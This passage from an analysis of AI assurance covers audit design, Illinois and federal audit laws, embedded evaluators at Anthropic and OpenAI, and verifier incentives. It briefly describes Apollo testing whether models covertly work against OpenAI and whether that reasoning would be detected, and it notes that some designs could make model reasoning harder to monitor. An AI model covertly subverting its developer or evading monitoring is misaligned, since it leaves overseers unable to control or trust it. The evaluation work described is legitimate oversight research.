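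Coverage needs its own row because, as Schuett reports of the three lines model, risk specialists may not realise that they see only what the product managers choose to show them. If the filter's owner supplies the list of products to check, any product the owner has forgotten will go unchecked, so billing or network records are a better source for the list.

The last column follows the rule that an assurer may repeat a measurement but may not design, own or repair what it judges. When an auditor reruns the 1,000 requests and gets 970 blocks instead of 990, there are two results to compare and a difference to explain. An auditor who wrote the definition of a prohibited request can check it only against their own opinion, and one who repaired the filter has a reason to find that it now works.

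The division is less clear when auditors give advice or write tests. The IIA expects internal auditors to give advice as well as assurance, and an auditor who finds an unfiltered product will naturally say that it needs a filter. This does little harm as long as the product's owner chooses the solution. Auditors can also write new test requests for their own use. But if the company adopts those requests as its official test, the auditors have designed the metric, and somebody else should audit it from then on.

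### Duplication, diffused responsibility and 2008

Auditors can check a sample of a developer's tests, which avoids the waste of having several groups repeat every test on the same filter. Suppose a developer has 200 risk metrics, of which 20 are wrong. Auditors who recalculate 20 metrics chosen at random have about an 89% chance of finding at least one of the wrong ones, which would be enough to show that the company has a problem. If only two of the 200 were wrong, the chance would fall to about 19%. Random sampling is therefore an efficient way to discover that a company is generally careless with its figures, but it gives little protection to any particular figure. For every release, auditors should recalculate the few metrics on which the release depends.

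A more troubling objection is that people take less care when they know that others will check. Schuett quotes two critics of the model who wrote that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Suppose each of three groups misses 20% of faults when it works carefully, and their errors are independent. Together they miss only 0.8%. If each group relaxes because of the other two and misses 60%, together they miss 21.6%, slightly more than one careful group would alone. The best protection is to make one named person responsible for each row of the table and to record who missed what after each failure, so that nobody can use the next check as an excuse.

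According to Schuett, the three lines model was probably first mentioned explicitly in 2003, and its popularity soared only after the 2008 crisis, when many risk managers first heard of it. This complicates critics' further claim that banks had three lines before the crisis and collapsed anyway. But banks did already have risk departments and internal auditors, and the reasons critics give for past failures would apply to AI developers too. Critics say that the people taking risks earned more by taking them, that their challengers were too close to them and often lacked the skill to argue, and that internal audit was only as good as the individuals in it.

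Schuett treats the three lines of defence model's record in past crises as weak evidence against it and its popularity as weak evidence in its favour. He found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Some research covers internal audit alone. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The sample was small, and risk may not have fallen as much as managers perceived.

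Schuett attributes the lack of evidence partly to the impossibility of randomised trials of how organisations are structured. That is too pessimistic in general, since Duflo and colleagues randomised the audit arrangements of 473 factories, but it is probably true of leading AI developers because there are so few. The case for dividing the work inside a company therefore rests mostly on evidence about self-review and conflicts of interest, and much less on any proof that three lines are the right number.

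### Small organisations

A company with 30 employees can't afford a risk department and an internal audit team, and it rarely needs them. US regulators accept that banks with simple operations can manage their models less rigorously, and that immaterial models may need little more than a record of their existence and some monitoring. A small organisation can still have one person produce a figure and another vouch for it.

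A housing charity, for example, might buy a chatbot to answer tenants' questions. The IT manager sets it up, and the head of tenant services owns the risk and decides whether to keep using it. A complaints handler who had no part in choosing the product tests it every few months with real questions from tenants. A trustee with no role in the project then reviews the test, asks which conversations it left out and what changed after the last mistake, and reports to the other trustees.

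The supplier may say that its filter blocks 99% of harmful answers. The FDIC tells banks to ask suppliers for test results and known limitations, but also to validate their own use of the product. The same advice suits the charity, because the 99% figure presumably comes from the supplier's test questions, which may include nothing about evictions or housing benefit.

The charity can also hire an auditor for a few days each year, as Monzo did on a larger scale in its early years. This is worth paying for if the chatbot begins to affect who gets a home, or if everyone in the organisation has worked on the project and nobody independent is left to assess it.

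## Outside assurers: appointment, payment, access and publication

Leading AI developers have trade secrets to protect, so they negotiate over who may examine them and on what terms. How far others can rely on the result depends largely on who appoints the assurer, who pays, what the assurer may see and what it may publish. Developers have mostly set these terms themselves, but Illinois has passed a law that will require audits, and a bill in Congress would set rules on all four.

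### How much an outsider can conclude

Brundage and colleagues sort audits of AI developers into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor must take on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline. As a near-term goal for the developers with the most advanced models, they propose AAL-2, where the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the whole company. The two highest levels, which are not yet feasible, leave fewer assumptions unchecked, and at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company.

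An AAL-1 auditor might confirm that the filter blocks 99% of prohibited requests by sending 1,000 requests to a model that the developer supplied for the purpose. An AAL-2 auditor could also interview staff and compare the filter's log with the traffic on every product. These checks would have had a good chance of exposing Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that the logs were genuine and complete, and that the developer wasn't running another model on computers it hadn't disclosed.

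The levels grade the evidence behind a conclusion, so an AAL-2 audit could still find that a company is careless. The scale also combines depth of access with breadth of scope, so it would be hard to place an assessor who spent months on one model's training data but never looked at the company's governance.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) classifies outside work by purpose. In confirmation, the outsider checks the developer's own tests and reasoning. In robustness work, the outsider applies different methods, which can include attacking the safeguards. In supplementation, the developer borrows expertise or staff it lacks, for example to build a test in a specialised field.

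In supplementation, the outsider does part of the developer's internal measurement, so the work isn't assurance. If the same organisation later confirmed the result, it would be reviewing its own work. Confirmation is good at catching errors such as the miscounted answer in Anthropic's survey, while robustness work has a better chance of finding a hazard the developer never listed.

The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, and that models near one might benefit from both. This is a sensible way to save effort, but the evidence that a model is far from the threshold usually comes from the developer's own tests, which the outsider is supposed to confirm. The Forum's members are the companies under assessment, and in its account they decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders.

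### Illinois and the limits of a compliance audit

Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. The state House had passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From 1 January 2028, developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, as MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains. The law requires an audit every year and sets rules for the auditor's access, the report and how long the developer keeps it.

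Individuals can't sue under the law, so enforcement depends on the state. The law also exempts some information from public-records requests, which makes the published summary more important. A business that buys an AI system will be able to read the summary, but it should check whether the audit covered the product it uses and when the auditor finished.

A compliance audit checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Suppose one company promises that its filter will block 90% of prohibited requests and achieves 91%, while another promises 99.5% and achieves 99%. The first company complies and the second doesn't, although the second has a much better filter. If customers and officials look only at compliance, developers have a reason to promise less, so somebody also needs to judge whether the promises are good enough.

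### Licensed verifiers in the federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require both judgements from the biggest companies.

| | Compliance audit | Assessment by a licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years |
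| Question | Does the company substantially follow its own framework? | Are the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate? |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who appoints | The developer | The developer, from organisations with a federal licence |
| First recipient | The developer | The developer and the government at the same time |

For the compliance audit, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all the material, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. To protect secrets, the developer may ban copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The auditor's report must assess internal controls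 in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out.

The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It is less clear whether the government would see the full text. One provision gives federal officials access to a redacted version, but another requires a developer that redacts what it publishes to send an unredacted copy to the Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security, a new post.

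The bill is clearer about licensed verifiers, which it calls independent verification organisations. Officials could obtain the unredacted report and supporting material on request, and could have any redaction they thought too broad reviewed. Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time stops the developer from negotiating over a finished report before officials see it. A verifier that decided an earlier favourable finding no longer held would have seven days to report this. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

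Under the bill, a verifier would have to judge safeguards adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits but might cause a $5 trillion catastrophe. It passes if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, which makes the expected loss $50 billion, but fails if the chance is 3%, which makes it $150 billion. This standard is difficult to apply because nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance of an unprecedented event from a 3% chance. Two competent verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and the developer would choose which of them to hire.

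Verifiers would also propose their own tests and methods when they applied for a licence. This would partly solve the shortage of agreed criteria, because the government could approve several approaches and learn from them. But a developer choosing its verifier would also be choosing the criteria used to assess it.

The bill also creates a self-review threat. The verifier recommends corrective actions, gives an opinion on whether the developer's response is adequate, and six months later assesses a system it helped design.

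The House sent the bill to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, and by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, according to Politico reporting cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

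The July version would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on third-party auditing. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws that version was aimed at, so it could have cancelled the Illinois audits before the first one took place. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

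According to AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage leads, the EU's Code of Practice already requires companies that sign it to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill, so it isn't neutral about these rules.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

While legislators were working on these rules, developers made voluntary arrangements. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026).

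These terms are much better than the vetoes METR accepted earlier, but their value depends on whether the redactions are lighter than those in METR's November study.

METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture (the models' internal design). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of architectural details because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. This exception could matter a great deal because some new designs might make a model's reasoning much harder to monitor. METR might need to know about such a design to judge whether a safeguard still works, and Anthropic would decide whether that reason was good enough.

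METR's team also works separately from the METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, and those researchers have no access to the team's work. This reduces the familiarity threat, but both groups still belong to an organisation that values its relationship with Anthropic.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. In the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review, which gives SecureBio a reason to please the company it is reviewing.

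Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise, deep access, freedom to publish, and independence. It takes independence to rule out holding Anthropic shares or depending on the company financially or operationally. Evaluators in the lowest tier don't yet have the freedom to publish. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

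### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz describes what each will do in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models could covertly work against the company. They will test four claims: that training didn't encourage such subversion, that strong tests and deliberate attacks don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reward-based training run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.

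The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly so that OpenAI's researchers can improve them. In the Forum's terms, this is supplementation, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. Transluce will do confirmation work, and Apollo and METR will do both confirmation and robustness work.

Critics quickly pointed out that these terms give the assessors far less access than an employee has. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who says the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent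 at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to read its conclusions with care, but many of the details come from the assessors' own announcements.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company also counts the agreements towards its commitments under the White House Accord.

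The scope may be a bigger problem than the access. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Each will examine one part of the system, and no one will assess whether the parts work together. He is still glad the work is happening, because no law required it and he considers the assessors credible.

### What each assessor may publish

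Publication terms have improved at OpenAI too. METR (2026) disclosed that in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. Under the November terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

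Information from conversations with employees comes under a stricter rule. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can check this if it has the system's records. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only that it asked for an attestation, didn't get one and had to limit its conclusions.

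This rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be mistaken and a report shouldn't repeat rumours. But it makes interviews least useful where an assessor has no other evidence. A fairer version would let the assessor publish an employee's claim as unconfirmed, with the company's reply.

| Arrangement | What the assessor can see | What limits it | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk assessors see | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Findings without approval, subject to narrow redactions it can dispute |
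| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one narrow investigation | Anthropic sets the tier of access | What Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | No Slack, and limits on talking to staff | Two reports, subject to redactions and the rule on attestation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents | Six weeks, and only selected material | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
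| Licensed verifier under the federal bill | Anything reasonably necessary, unredacted | Security rules tailored to protect secrets | A full report to the government and a redacted one to the public |

The bill would give outside assurers the strongest rights, partly because it would fine developers up to $1 million a day for refusing access. Of the rights evaluators already have, METR's are the strongest, but they depend on an agreement with the company it evaluates.

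### Three dismissals

Formal access is of limited use if employees are afraid to talk to assessors. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach went beyond what the three researchers it fired had described in a public letter, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside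 safety researcher. Security officers looked through their personal phones and found that some of the three had set their messages to this person to disappear.

The researchers dispute this account. Korbak wrote that the one reason OpenAI gave him, and only verbally, was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property. In their letter, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

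The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. People use disappearing messages to hide leaks, but also out of ordinary caution. OpenAI hasn't said what information it thinks the researchers shared, and it may have good reasons not to. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule while doing work the company had encouraged.

On either account, employees have learned that working closely with an assessor can be dangerous, but not exactly what to avoid. Suppose ten employees know about a fault and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an assessor. The assessor then has about an 89% chance of hearing about it. If fear lowers each employee's chance of mentioning it to 2%, the assessor's chance of hearing about it falls to about 18%.

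Clear written rules would help honest employees and make real leaks easier to punish. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague, except for the listed categories. The Illinois law prohibits retaliation against people who disclose violations of it in good faith, but an ordinary conversation with an assessor might not count as such a disclosure.

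### The case for competing verifiers

In all the arrangements so far, the developer chooses who examines it. Supporters of licensed private verifiers accept this because they think the alternatives are worse. Legislators and government agencies understand AI systems less well than developers do, and detailed rules go out of date quickly. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to safety standards.

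Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such laws, argues that competing verifiers would keep improving their methods as long as they were accountable for real-world outcomes. Fathom has a stake in this model, which it has spent two years developing, according to its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The Foundation for American Innovation praises the federal bill for licensing organisations instead of writing technical standards into law.

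Verifiers that compete for developers' business will get better at whatever those developers want. Some developers will want a rigorous verifier because rigour impresses their own customers or insurers, but others will choose the verifier that provides a valid report with the least trouble.

This is the main objection in the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, and it applies to the federal bill and several state plans. Connecticut has created a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court. California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have gone further by shielding certified developers from some lawsuits. Legal protection encourages developers to seek verification, but it also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to them.

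The conflict matters when honesty would cost the verifier more than leniency. Suppose, for illustration, that a verifier makes a profit of $5 million a year from one developer, and an unfavourable report would raise the chance of losing this client by 30 percentage points. The expected cost of honesty is then about $1.5 million a year. Leniency would cost the verifier money only if somebody found out. If only a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year would reveal the truth, and losing its licence would cost the verifier $50 million, the expected cost of leniency is just $50,000 a year.

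If the government re-examines one report in five and detects leniency half of the time, the expected cost of leniency rises to $5 million. Honesty then becomes more profitable for the verifier, even though the developer still chooses who verifies its work. In this example, re-examining slightly more than 6% of reports would be enough to make honesty more profitable. Holding verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" is therefore a weak safeguard against rare catastrophes unless somebody also re-checks their work. The bill would allow the government to order a new assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, but it wouldn't require random checks like those in Gujarat.

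The bill also gives verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier whose client turns out to have inadequate safeguards can keep its licence if it had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy that the client failed to carry out. However, this rule also gives verifiers a reason to list every problem they can think of, which could hide the important ones.

### Other ways to choose and pay

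| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Fees that can't depend on the result | The developer can't pay extra for a good report | It can hire somebody else next time |
| A fixed term that the developer can't end | It can't dismiss a strict assurer | It still makes the first choice |
| A pooled fund with random assignment | It neither chooses nor pays the assurer directly | There must be several qualified assurers without ties to it |
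| Mandatory liability insurance | A party that would have to pay for a disaster examines the risk | An insurer's losses stop at the policy limit |
| A public examiner | The government chooses and pays | It needs skilled staff, legal powers and protection from political pressure |

Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

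A pooled fund with random assignment has the best experimental support. Collecting the money would be easy, since the federal bill already charges developers fees to pay for a public register. Random assignment is harder because there may be too few independent organisations to choose from. For example, if only four can judge a test of biological misuse, but two have helped the developer build its tests and a third has just hired one of the developer's managers, only one is left. Appointing an assurer for a fixed term of a few years would be more practical at first. It would remove the threat of dismissal, though an assurer who stays for long can become too familiar with the developer's staff.

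The Institute for Law & AI favours mandatory insurance because an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates the risk. In the earlier example, an insurer with a $1 billion policy would face an expected cost of $1 million a year from the same 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, 20 times the verifier's. But a catastrophe that did $1 trillion of damage would cost the insurer no more than one that did $1 billion, so its incentive is weakest, relative to the damage, for the worst outcomes. Insurers also have few past claims to learn from, and some have asked governments whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies.

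Making verifiers liable would give them a similar stake, but the federal bill would largely shield them from lawsuits. People who suffered a loss in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A verifier that had followed the rules couldn't be guilty of such misconduct. Some protection is probably necessary, since few organisations would accept this work if one honest mistake could bankrupt them. Brundage and colleagues propose narrower protection that depends on following best practice and avoids leaving a gap in liability. Protecting careless verifiers as well as careful ones seems hard to justify when the developer chooses and pays them.

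Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wants the government to examine each large developer's compliance and the adequacy of its framework from the start. Under its proposal, accredited private verifiers could add to this work later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Government examination removes the commercial conflict of interest but not political pressure, since a government that wants its national companies to stay ahead may not welcome a finding that a model is unsafe.

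Public examiners also need the power to demand access or delay a release, without which they have little advantage over private ones. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body with a strong technical staff, but it could not properly test the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the safeguards worked.

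### Too few assessors

All these remedies require people who can judge the evidence. In 2025 the Forum found few organisations capable of rigorous and secure assessments, and according to an article in Fortune (2026), most expertise in the safety of advanced AI is inside the companies that build it.

The number of people needed may be smaller than this suggests. Apollo's work at OpenAI will take six people four months, or 24 person-months, to test four claims. The same amount of work twice a year at five developers would take 240 person-months, or 20 people working full-time. Even if a complete assessment took ten times as much, 200 people would be enough. Large accounting firms employ far more than that, but very few of their staff could do this job, and many of those who could own shares in a developer or recently worked for one. Stricter independence rules make the shortage worse in the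 short term.

Too little time can have the same effect as too few people. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident involved three researchers who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

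The federal bill partly allows for the shortage. A licensed verifier could subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for the whole assessment, and Congress would receive an annual report on the number and independence of verifiers. But developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the government had licensed one that could take on a client. If no organisation qualified, the largest developers would need only the compliance audit.
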